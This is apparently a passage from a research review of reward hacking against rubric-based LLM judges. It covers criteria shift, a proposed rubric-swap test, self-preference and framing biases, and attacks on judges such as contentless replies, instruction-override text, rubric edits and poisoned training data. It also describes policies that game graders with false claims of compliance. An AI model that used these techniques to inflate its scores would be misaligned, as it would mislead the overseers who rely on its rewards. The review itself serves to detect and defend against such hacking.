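In the formula, criteria shift changes the weights p, while fooling the grader makes a mark s too high. Superficial compliance can leave every mark correct, because the fault is in what the criterion leaves out. Shan and Shao's example is a policy that learns to favor completeness by writing long answers with little substance.

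Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured grader errors separately from faults in the rubric. They trained policies against fixed rubrics and had three stronger judges apply the same rubrics to the answers. When a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded medical answers during training, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited (weighted by importance) early on and 65% later. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

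But using a stronger judge did not correct the rubric's flaws. Even when a policy was trained with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers. None of this was criteria shift, because every rubric stayed the same.

In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a policy with Rubric-ARM as the judge and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of explicit instructions such as word limits. Of the policy's 541 responses, 56 claimed to have followed the instructions, compared with one from the original model. Yet the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. These claims could not have changed the criteria, because Rubric-ARM writes its rubric from the question alone. If they raised the training score, they did so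 by persuading the judge that the answer met the criteria, which could easily be mistaken for criteria shift.

A sentence such as "I have checked every fact" could lead a response-aware judge to give a higher mark for accuracy, or to drop accuracy from the rubric because the matter seems settled. The score would rise either way, so finding the cause requires a test that controls which criteria the judge applies.

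### A rubric-swap test

A rubric-swap test grades each answer under the rubric written for the other. The judge first reads each answer separately and writes a rubric for it, complete with weights. The tester then freezes both rubrics and has the same grader apply each one to both answers, with a single answer and a single rubric in each call. For the worked example, the results would be:

| | Rubric written for y | Rubric written for y′ |
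|---|---|---|
| Score of y | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Score of y′ | 0.42 | 0.72 |

During training, each answer is scored only under its own rubric, so y′ appears to win by 0.72 to 0.50. But when both answers are scored under the same rubric, y wins, whichever rubric is used. Both answers score higher under the rubric written for y′ because it gives so much weight to tone. The four scores are also enough to calculate both versions of the split, including the one that starts from the weights for y′.

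Shan and Shao suggest that "cross-rubric consistency checks" could detect reward hacking, but they don't develop the idea into a procedure. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) comes close to a swap. A fixed judge scored five answers to each of 18 tasks under two rubrics, one written by a model and the other designed to match a known standard of honesty. The top answer under the model-written rubric was dishonest in 27.8% of tasks, compared with 44.4% for a random pick. No way of choosing could have done better, because five of the 18 tasks (27.8%) had no honest answer to pick. But all five answers to a task shared the same pair of rubrics, so the experiment cannot show whether an answer changes the criteria.

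A proper test that swaps rubrics between answers must measure chance variation, because a judge may write two different rubrics for the same answer. The tester can have the judge write several rubrics for each answer and check whether rubrics for different answers differ more than rubrics for the same answer. Some criteria will also make no sense after the swap, such as a check of code for an answer that has none. The tester can make these criteria conditional, or drop them and rescale the other weights, so that an answer isn't penalized for lacking something the task never required.

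If the judge wrote one rubric for a whole group, the tester has no second rubric to swap in. The tester can instead remove one answer, have the judge write a new rubric from the remaining answers, and grade the full group with it. If the removed answer ranks lower under the new rubric, its presence had helped produce criteria that favored it.

The test also works only if the written rubric determines the score, which may not be the case if the judge picks a winner first and justifies it afterwards. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found signs of this when they trained a judge by rewarding only its final verdict. Its accuracy in naming the better answer rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, while its accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A tester should check that the frozen rubric reproduces the judge's original score before swapping anything. If it doesn't, the answer may have influenced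 the verdict in a way that doesn't appear in the written criteria, and the swap wouldn't detect it.

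## Do judges write different criteria after reading an answer, and do those criteria decide the verdict?

A trained model can gain by steering a judge's criteria only if reading an answer changes which criteria the judge writes and those criteria affect the score. Researchers have tested each condition in settings where no model was trying to exploit the judge. Their results suggest that answers do influence the criteria, but that verdicts depend on the written criteria less than a reader of the judge's rubric would expect.

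### People change their criteria while grading

Researchers first described the effect in people. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool that suggests grading criteria and asks the user to mark sample outputs as good or bad. Nine engineers and other practitioners tried it on named entities that a language model had extracted from 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. The researchers called this criteria drift.

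Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them began by requiring every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but wanted to require this only of most entities after seeing how much the outputs varied. Unlike adding a criterion, which makes the standard stricter, this change let more outputs pass without any output getting better.

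Shankar and colleagues concluded that people cannot fully settle their criteria before seeing outputs. If so, a judge may have good reason to read an answer before setting its criteria. But in the proper-noun case, the graders adjusted the standard to the answers, and a policy would benefit from a judge that did the same.

### What language models add after seeing answers

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) compared people and language models in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the same work. Each domain had three tasks, such as advising someone with Crohn's disease or giving a student a hint about an equation.

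Everyone first wrote criteria from the task alone. They then read three answers, written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and revised their criteria or added new ones. The models received their own earlier criteria along with the answers.

The total number of criteria stayed broadly similar, but their subjects changed. The table gives the average number of criteria per person or model for some nutrition themes. The first number in each cell is for criteria written from the task alone, and the second is for those added or revised after reading the answers.

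| Theme | Language models | Dietitians | Lay users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet safety | 1.2 → 0.2 | 1.2 → 2.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Dietary information | 10.0 → 6.4 | 5.0 → 4.2 | 5.4 → 2.4 |
| Dietary management | 3.6 → 8.2 | 3.4 → 3.6 | 2.2 → 1.4 |
| Understandable output | 1.2 → 0.4 | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 |
| Visual formatting | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 |

The dietitians wrote no criteria about understandable wording before reading the answers, but wrote more than four each afterward. The models shifted toward criteria about dietary management. After reading, the dietitians added further criteria on diet safety, while the models added almost none. This does not necessarily mean the models dropped safety as a criterion, since their earlier criteria could still apply.

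All three groups wrote criteria based on features that the answers already had. One answer began by stating that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then required answers to give that verdict right away. In mathematics, the number of criteria about visual formatting rose from 0 to 1.8 per teacher and from 0 to 0.8 per model. The models did not show the same rise in nutrition.

People also added criteria in response to what was wrong or missing in the answers. A dietitian added a criterion excluding the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended diets she considered unsuitable. A lay user asked for a calorie threshold that the answers had not specified. Szymanski and colleagues found no such corrective criteria from the models, which mostly described what the answers already contained.

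As a result, a model could write a criterion that required every answer to make the same choice as the one it had just read. After reading an answer to an algebra problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that a response should identify multiplying both sides by 4 as the next logical step. An answer that started with another valid step would fail that criterion. In another case, a teacher wanted the hint to stop after the first step so that the student could continue, but GPT-4o added a criterion that required a breakdown of the later steps.

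Reading an answer sometimes led a model to add an important criterion it had missed. Dietitians required from the start that cereal advice state the sugar content, while Claude 3.5 Haiku added a similar criterion only after reading an answer that mentioned it. But a judge that relies on answers to bring up important points can miss the ones they leave out. In the chest-pain example, Answer B never mentions calling emergency services, so nothing in it would lead the judge to require that advice.

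The study is good evidence that models draw criteria from answers, but weaker evidence about how strongly they do so. It had no control in which the models revised their criteria without seeing any answers, so some of the change may have come from the request to revise. Each model also read all three answers together, so the experiment can't show whether one answer would have led to different criteria than another. The models were released in 2024 or earlier and received minimal instructions. The researchers didn't grade answers with the resulting criteria, so it's unclear how much the changes would have affected scores.

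### A sample answer makes rubrics more accurate

In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on grading. They had language models write one rubric from the question alone and another from the question plus a sample answer. The model that wrote the rubrics also wrote the sample, so it was not one of the answers to be graded. They tested which rubric better identified the preferred answers on three benchmarks: RewardBench-2, JudgeBench (pairs with one objectively correct answer) and PPE (human preferences and tasks with checkable answers).

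| Model writing and applying the rubric | RewardBench-2, without → with sample | JudgeBench, without → with sample | PPE, without → with sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.4 → 40.3 | 35.1 → 40.9 | 31.2 → 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6 → 50.7 | 32.3 → 35.1 | 34.0 → 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.3 → 54.9 | 37.1 → 47.4 | 44.0 → 48.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.2 → 62.4 | 54.3 → 67.7 | 40.1 → 52.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.3 → 64.4 | 56.5 → 67.8 | 43.3 → 52.8 |

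The sample helped in all 15 comparisons, by 2.8 to 13.4 percentage points. So reading an answer changed the rubrics enough to change many verdicts. Sample-based rubrics also made better rewards for training. A small policy scored 25.6 on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, before training, 26.0 after training with rubrics written from the question alone, and 28.7 after training with sample-based rubrics.

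These figures don't show how the criteria changed. The Qwen models scored well below 50% on JudgeBench, where picking at random would be right half the time, probably because their rubrics often gave both answers the same score and the benchmark counted ties as mistakes. A sample may have helped mainly by making the criteria more specific, which would produce fewer ties.

Another experiment suggests that part of the gain came from having more, or more varied, criteria. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote rubrics five times without a sample and pooled them, it scored 39.1 on RewardBench-2, close to the 40.3 it got from one rubric with a sample. Doing the same with a sample raised the score to 43.9, so the sample still helped.

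The sample was never one of the answers being graded, so a judge may be able to get much of the benefit of reading an answer without giving a policy any way to influence the rubric.

### Reversing a criterion often leaves the verdict unchanged

Steering the criteria would achieve little if the judge reached the same verdict under any criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the criteria affect the verdict by reversing them. It used 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with answers from two small models, Gemma and Llama. A third model rewrote one criterion for each conversation to mean the opposite, and the researchers inspected the rewrites. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then graded the same answer under both versions.

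If the two versions are exact opposites, an answer that meets one must fail the other, so the verdict should always change. It usually didn't:

| Verdicts under the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Failed both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Passed both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The judge mostly failed the answer under both versions of the criterion. It may have rated the answers poorly overall, or tended to fail everything. Some double failures could also have been correct. If a criterion changes from "recommends an X-ray" to "recommends against an X-ray", an answer that never mentions X-rays fails both. Whether this explains many cases depends on how the rewritten criteria handled omissions.

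The judge also had trouble telling whether an answer met a criterion. In a separate test, the researchers kept the criterion fixed and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The judge got both verdicts right in only 37.7% of 493 pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. Random verdicts would produce 25% for each. A judge with this weakness will also miss many changes to the criterion itself.

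More capable judges should do better, so the low rates from Bagaria and colleagues are a poor estimate for today's strongest judges. More capable judges still make errors, though. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which tested judges on research reports and coding tasks, found substantial noise when advanced models checked detailed criteria. Weaker models were also highly sensitive to the prompt's wording.

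The same researchers found that the judge's verdict on a criterion can usually be predicted from the criterion's wording. They trained a classifier to do this without seeing the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy, which corrects for how often each verdict occurs, ranged from 80% to 88% across answers from four models, compared with 50% for chance.

This does not prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are hard enough that most answers fail them, and a classifier can learn which ones. But criteria that the judge nearly always passes are easy points for a policy, whether or not the judge considered the answers.

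### Judges add preferences that the rubric does not contain

A rubric can also leave the result open. If it asks for safety and concision but gives no weights, and one answer is safer while the other is shorter, either could win. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) calls it "silent value completion" when a judge picks a clear winner anyway, without stating the extra assumption its choice requires.

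In these tests, judges that do not reason at length before answering invented a majority rule, choosing whichever answer won on more criteria. All 577 of the unsupported picks that stayed the same when the answers were swapped followed that rule, although the test had banned it. A frontier reasoning model also left out the premise behind its trade-off when it graded full response texts under unspecified rubrics.

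Researchers can estimate how much of a judge's overall verdict the criteria explain. The judge scores each answer on every criterion and also gives an overall score. A regression then predicts the overall score from the criterion scores, using the best-fitting weights and allowing for interactions between criteria. R², the share of variation in the overall score that the regression explains, would be 1 if the criterion scores fully determined the overall score.

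*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier R² measurements ranging from 0.10 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. Even for GPT-4o-mini, the criterion scores did not explain about a quarter of the variation. Hidden preferences don't account for all of the unexplained variation, because random variation in the scores also lowers R².

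The way a rubric's levels are numbered can affect a judge's grades, even when their descriptions stay the same. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a grading scale, kept the description of each level, and then converted the scores back. A judge that followed only the descriptions would have given the same grades, apart from random variation. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, no judge was fully immune to the change, although the size of the effect varied.

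### Rewriting a rubric can change many verdicts

Other evidence shows that criteria can have a large effect. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, searched for rubric edits that looked like ordinary improvements and preserved a judge's accuracy on one dataset but reduced it on another. They call the result rubric-induced preference drift. They changed only the rubric, not the judge's parameters or the answers.

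In the most extreme case, Qwen3-14B's accuracy in matching human preferences about harmlessness rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the first dataset but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the second, not far above chance. The largest fall for helpfulness was from 61.9% to 52.4%. The edited rubrics also lowered the accuracy of judges that were not used in the search. For example, Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 60.5% on the same harmlessness data.

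In blind comparisons, language models and people preferred the edited rubrics to the originals, so Ding and colleagues attribute the drift to changes in how the judge weighed its criteria rather than to confusing wording. Their examples fit this explanation. One edited rubric emphasized brevity more and led the judge to choose an answer with too little information. Another treated refusal as the safest response, even to harmless requests.

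The edited rubrics also produced worse policies in training. The researchers trained policies on preferences from judges using either the original or the edited rubrics, then had another model compare the results. Policies trained with the edited rubrics won only 40.2% of comparisons on one target dataset and 41.7% on another. In the worst case, taking a majority vote of three judges only reduced the drop in accuracy from 27.9 points to 25.7.

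A rubric can matter this much even though reversing a criterion often changes nothing, because the studies used different judges and asked them different questions. Qwen2.5-7B decided whether one answer met one criterion, while the larger judges in the rubric-editing study chose between two answers. When two answers are close, a small change in emphasis can change the winner.

The search also made a difference. Ding and colleagues searched for the most damaging edits, whereas the reversal test averaged over many criteria. When they generated new rubrics without feedback on performance, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the target data fell by only 2 to 5 points. Most changes to a rubric may therefore have modest effects, and a few very large ones. Reinforcement learning also searches for whatever raises the score, so a policy might find some of the changes with large effects. But the policy could influence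 the rubric only through its answers, while the researchers could rewrite it freely.

### Identical criteria, different treatment

A judge can also apply the same criteria more generously to some answers than to others. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether judges favor their own answers when the criteria are objective. It used IFEval and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench because a program can check each criterion and show when the judge is wrong.

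They measure how often the judge passes answers on criteria that those answers actually fail. They then divide the rate for the judge's own answers by its average rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 had a self-preference ratio of about 20, gpt-oss-120b about 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 1.8. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct overall, so its high ratio compares error rates that were mostly low. Qwen3-235B showed no self-preference. On IFEval, nearly every judge had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the twelve.

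GPT-5 might have favored its own programs because it is a strong programmer, so its mistakes are subtler and harder to spot. To check, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest. This difficulty may explain part of the bias, but probably not all of it.

HealthBench has no program that determines the correct verdicts, so the researchers compared each judge with a majority vote of five judges. Relative to how it treated other models, GPT-5 gave itself 4 to 5 extra points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model gave itself almost 11. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. Combining several judges reduced self-preference on IFEval but did not remove it.

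This bias would not necessarily distort training, because GRPO cancels out any bonus that all the answers in a group share. But if the judge favored answers that resembled its own writing more than others in the group did, training could push the policy toward the judge's style, even with objective criteria that never change. Pombal and colleagues did not train policies to test this.

### How much would steering gain, and how much would a fixed rubric prevent?

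When a verdict depends only partly on the rubric, a policy gains less by changing the criteria. But fixing the criteria also prevents less. A simple model, offered here only as an illustration, shows why:

R = λr + (1 − λ)h

Here r is the score under the rubric, h is the judge's overall impression of the answer, and λ is the share of the result that the rubric determines. In the example of accuracy and tone from the previous section, answer y scored 0.50. The less accurate answer y′ scored 0.72 under its own rubric and 0.42 under the rubric written for y. Suppose the judge's overall impression is 0.50 for y and 0.70 for y′ because of its friendly tone. The table gives the lead of y′ over y.

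| | Each answer has its own rubric | Both answers have the rubric for y |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric determines everything (λ = 1) | +0.22 | −0.08 |
| Rubric determines half (λ = 0.5) | +0.21 | +0.06 |

With λ = 1, the more accurate answer wins when the judge applies the same rubric to both. With λ = 0.5, the criteria shift contributes 0.15 to the lead instead of 0.30, but y′ still wins under a shared rubric, where its tone no longer affects the criteria but still affects the judge's impression.

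A developer can raise λ by having the judge check each criterion separately and having a program apply the weights, as Gunjal and colleagues did in one of their designs. The judge then can't choose its own trade-off between safety and concision. However, the double failures in the reversal test and the self-preference on objective criteria both suggest that the judge's general impression of an answer can still influence the individual marks.

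## What do framing effects and deliberate attacks reveal about LLM judges?

Researchers have found many ways to change a judge's general impression of an answer, including relabeling answers, rearranging the judge's prompt and writing answers designed to deceive it. When the score rises, the judge may have been too generous on a criterion it was given, chosen different criteria, or misunderstood its task. Only choosing different criteria would be criteria shift, and most of these experiments fixed the criteria in advance.

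### Author labels

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges give different scores when the prompt says who made the work. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ingredients from a shared list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. They chose ingredients rather than writing anything so that writing style couldn't affect the scores. The same models then graded the resulting sets from 1 to 7 on four fixed criteria, such as originality and coherence.

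Without labels, the judges showed no significant overall preference for their own sets once the analysis controlled for set quality and each judge's strictness. The researchers then paired each judge's own sets with other models' sets that it had scored about equally. They presented each set twice, once as the judge's own work and once as another language model's, so half the labels were false. Sets scored 0.43 points higher on average when labeled as the judge's own. Which model had actually made the set had no measurable effect on the score. Compared with their unlabeled scores, six of the ten judges scored sets higher when they were labeled as the judge's own and lower when they were labeled as another model's.

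Pombal and colleagues found self-preference without any labels, but their judges read full answers, whose style may have given away the author.

The 0.43 points came entirely from the marks on the four given criteria, because the total was their plain average. In a second experiment, the ten judges graded 90 research proposals on a scale of 1 to 10. An "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points and overall scores by 0.20 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so it did more than make the judges generous. This result is harder to interpret because the judges gave the overall score themselves. They may have weighed the criteria differently as well as marking them differently, and the experiment did not separate these two effects.

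In training, the developer controls the labels. If every answer in a GRPO group has the same label, most of its effect should cancel out.

### The order of scores and criteria

The order in which a rubric lists its scores can also affect which score a judge gives. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight judges rubrics that described each score from 1 to 5, and listed the descriptions in ten orders. Each score appeared equally often in each position, so a judge that relied only on the descriptions would pick each position 20% of the time.

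On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position (27.8%) over the last (16.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Averaging scores over the ten orders instead of using one fixed order changed the top-ranked of four answers on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of those changes may only be ties being broken, since a judge that repeats a single order gives mostly whole-number scores.

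When one prompt asked for marks on several criteria, moving a criterion up or down the list also changed its average mark, by as much as 0.80 points out of 5. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

An answer can't change the order of the criteria if the developer has fixed it. But a judge that writes its own rubric also chooses the order, so an answer could in principle affect the marks by changing only the order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues did not test this. They did find that shuffling the score descriptions improved agreement with human raters, and that using three different orders gave about 70% of the improvement that ten gave.

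### Misleading references and incomplete rubrics

Developers often give judges extra material, such as a reference answer or a rubric, to make them more accurate. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether this material also makes judges easier to mislead. They took 1,056 pairs of answers from 12 kinds of task and had a model rewrite the weaker answer in each pair to exploit the reference without changing the answer's meaning. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge scored the better answer higher, for four of the six judges.

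| Judge | Original pairs, without → with reference | Rewritten pairs, without → with reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5 → 70.6 | 56.7 → 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2 → 74.0 | 59.7 → 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 → 72.9 | 64.3 → 59.8 |
| o4-mini | 73.6 → 76.3 | 64.9 → 63.9 |

The reference raised accuracy on the original pairs and lowered it on the rewritten ones. But most of the drop on rewritten pairs came from the rewriting itself, which lowered these judges' accuracy by 8 to 11 points even without a reference. The rewritten answers may have fooled the judges, or some may have been better, since they resembled a good answer. In a parallel test with rubrics, having the rubric lowered the six judges' accuracy on rewritten pairs by 0.1 to 2.2 points, which is at most about 23 of 1,056 pairs.

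In a test closer to the question of criteria, the researchers altered pieces of creative writing to exploit qualities that the rubric didn't mention. Depending on the judge, the score rose by at least half a point for 15% to 29% of the altered pieces, compared with 4% to 19% of unaltered ones. For each judge, the difference was 8 to 12 percentage points. This supports one part of the case for criteria shift, that a policy gains when a relevant criterion is missing. But the gaps were in the rubric from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that an answer can make a judge leave out a criterion.

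*Curse of Knowledge* also describes a halo effect, in which judges give similar marks on every criterion even when an answer is clearly weaker on some. A friendly tone could then raise the mark for accuracy without any change to the written rubric.

A judge given a long rubric may not use all of it, so some criteria may have little effect on the score. When role-play dialogues contained 20 distinct faults, each tied to its own criterion, a judge that graded all the dimensions together reported no more than about 15. Grading one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the judge then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none.

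### Replies with no content

The most striking failures occurred on a task that seems much easier. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a correct reference answer and a reply, and asked whether the reply's final answer matched the reference. Their ten test replies contained no answer, so the judge should have rejected them all. Some were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and others were stock phrases that usually introduce a solution.

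The table shows how often judges accepted these replies. The average covers all ten replies on five sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions, and the worst case is the highest rate for any one reply on any one set.

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
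| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Size did not protect them, since Qwen2.5-72B did far worse than Qwen2.5-7B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote of five judgments did not reliably help either. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%.

The judges had only one criterion, whether the reply matched the reference, so the replies could not have changed which criteria they applied. Some of the judges seem to have performed the wrong task. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the reply and the reference, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of research on attacks and defenses, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) attribute the flaw to judges solving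 the question themselves instead of checking the reply. Such a judge might answer yes because its own solution matches the reference.

This explanation fits most of the results but is incomplete. For the two sets of general reasoning questions, removing the question lowered the rate from 51.4% to 4.9% on one set, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other. Zhao and colleagues describe their own account of the mechanism as preliminary.

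They also trained judges to resist these replies. They added 20,000 examples to an existing set of 160,000 graded ones. In each added example, the reply was only the first sentence of a solution and was labeled as wrong. None of the ten test replies appeared in the added examples. The smaller of the two resulting judges, Master-RM-7B, accepted contentless replies 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst. It agreed with human graders on real answers as often as GPT-4o did.

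Most of this resistance came from ordinary training in the task. Another judge, built on the same Qwen2.5-7B and trained only on the original 160,000 examples, averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. The added examples mainly reduced the worst case, which was 11.5% without them. This is encouraging for developers, but the judge had one clear criterion to apply, and deciding what matters in a medical answer or a story is not as simple to learn.

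### Fifteen attacks and eight defenses

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built RobustJudge, a test system for comparing attacks on judges under the same conditions. They started with deliberately poor answers, which people had checked, and modified them with 15 attacks. Eight attacks added or substituted text in a fixed way, and seven searched for text that would raise the score.

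The strongest attack combined several simple manipulations. On translation tasks, it succeeded 94.6% of the time when judges scored one answer alone and 51.1% of the time when they compared it with a good answer. For single answers, the researchers subtract the change in the answer's quality, as estimated by an automatic measure, from the change in the judge's score, and count any positive result as a success. An attack can therefore succeed without changing the judge's score if the added text lowers the estimated quality. The pairwise figure includes mistakes the judge would have made without an attack.

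The size of the score change is more informative than the success rate. Across seven attacks, the success rate against GPT-5 was 82.8%, but the average unjustified gain was only about 1.2 points out of 10. Against gpt-oss-120b, the success rate was 92.1% and the average gain was about 2.6 points. One attack that tried to override the judge's instructions gained about 8.6 points against gpt-oss-120b. A judge that follows instructions inside an answer is no longer doing its task, whatever its criteria are.

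Vulnerability also depended on the task. Across three attacks and four judges, the poor answer won 69.6% of pairwise comparisons for text summaries, but only 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that summaries are easier to exploit because judges have to balance partly subjective criteria. For open-ended tasks like summarization, developers tend to use judges that write their own criteria.

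The wording of the judge's prompt made a large difference. The table shows how often one attack succeeded in pairwise translation tests with four prompt templates. All but the plain template list criteria.

| Judge | Plain | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimized by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
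| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

Stating criteria did not consistently protect the judges. The Arena-Hard template was the safest for Llama-3.1-8B and by far the most dangerous for Mistral-7B. The optimized template did well for three judges, but OpenChat-3.5 did worse with it than with any other, even though the researchers had used that judge to develop it. The templates differ in several ways, so the results can't show which part of the wording matters. A developer who changes the judge or the prompt needs to test the new combination.

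None of the eight defenses was both effective and harmless. Without a defense, attacks on translation judges succeeded about 60% of the time. Splitting the text into different tokens before the judge reads it reduced the success rate to 17%, but preserved only about 30% of the judge's normal scoring of honest answers. Using another language model to detect attacks reduced the success rate to 27%, but the detector rejected a third of honest answers. In training, many good answers would therefore get no reward. Marking the answer off with delimiters, or reminding the judge of its instructions, barely affected scores for honest answers but did not make attacks less successful.

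The researchers also tested a commercial judge from Alibaba Cloud, which scores five fixed qualities and gives an overall score. Standard attacks had little effect on it. But when they added long irrelevant text to one flawed answer, the overall score varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10 depending on the text's length. This result comes from a single answer, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how often.

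### Attack studies rarely record the judge's criteria

Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, selected from 863, and distinguish attacks that corrupt a judge before use from attacks contained in the material it grades. In one study of the first kind, tampering with 1% of a judge's training data tripled the attacker's score. They also put Ding and colleagues' rubric edits in this group. Attacks of the second kind include hidden instructions, short phrases that raise the score of almost any text, and small changes to how words appear. The best defense in one comparison was a committee of seven different models, which reduced the attack success rate to 10–19%.

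A summary of nine attack studies lists the measures each one used, such as success rates, score increases and false acceptances. None of these measures concerns the criteria a judge wrote. A limited search beyond those nine also found no study that recorded a judge's stated criteria during an attack.

These experiments show that an answer can change a judge's verdict without deserving to, but not that it does so by changing the judge's criteria. A higher score isn't enough to show that, because judges with fixed criteria also give undeserved scores. Verdicts can also stay the same when the criterion changes, as they often did when Bagaria and colleagues reversed it in their tests. Researchers could check whether the criteria changed by applying the rubric-swap test described earlier to the same answer with and without the manipulation.

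Training also may not discover an attack that a person can design. A person knows that a judge will read the text and can write instructions to it, but training can reinforce only what the policy happens to produce. A policy that starts from ordinary answers would rarely produce elaborate instructions to a judge by chance, but it produces stock phrases that introduce a solution all the time. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem of contentless replies when a policy they were training began to produce almost nothing else.

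Attacks that search for high scores resemble training more closely than fixed manipulations do. In RobustJudge, they generally did worse than the best fixed manipulations, but the researchers limited each search, and some of the attacks were developed on one model and then used on another. A policy in training gets scores for many thousands of answers from the same judge it needs to influence.

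## Have trained policies changed what a judge looks for?

At least two trained policies have learned to change the standard that a judge applied to their answers. Neither trained against a judge that writes a separate rubric for each answer, so they are only indirect evidence that a policy could steer such a judge. Other policies have raised their scores in ways that can look similar. Some fooled the grader, which applied the right criterion but wrongly found that the answer met it. Another substituted the task, so the judge graded a solution to a different problem from the one asked.

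### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, March 2026) provides the fullest evidence. The researchers compared judges by the policies trained against them. They used 0-to-9 scores from a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and had the reference judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

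Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their thinking first. The reasoning judges learned by imitating the reference judge's own written reasoning and then practiced with reinforcement learning. Their reward for a predicted score ŝ, when the reference judge had given s, was

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

so a judge that was off by three points lost about 0.11.

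All the judges worked from general instructions that stayed the same for every prompt. The most important criterion was whether the answer carried out the user's instruction, followed by qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The instructions also told the judge to treat any answer crafted to get a high score as very poor. The researchers added this rule because policies in their preliminary experiments had produced such answers.

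They started from three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and ran for up to 1,200 steps.

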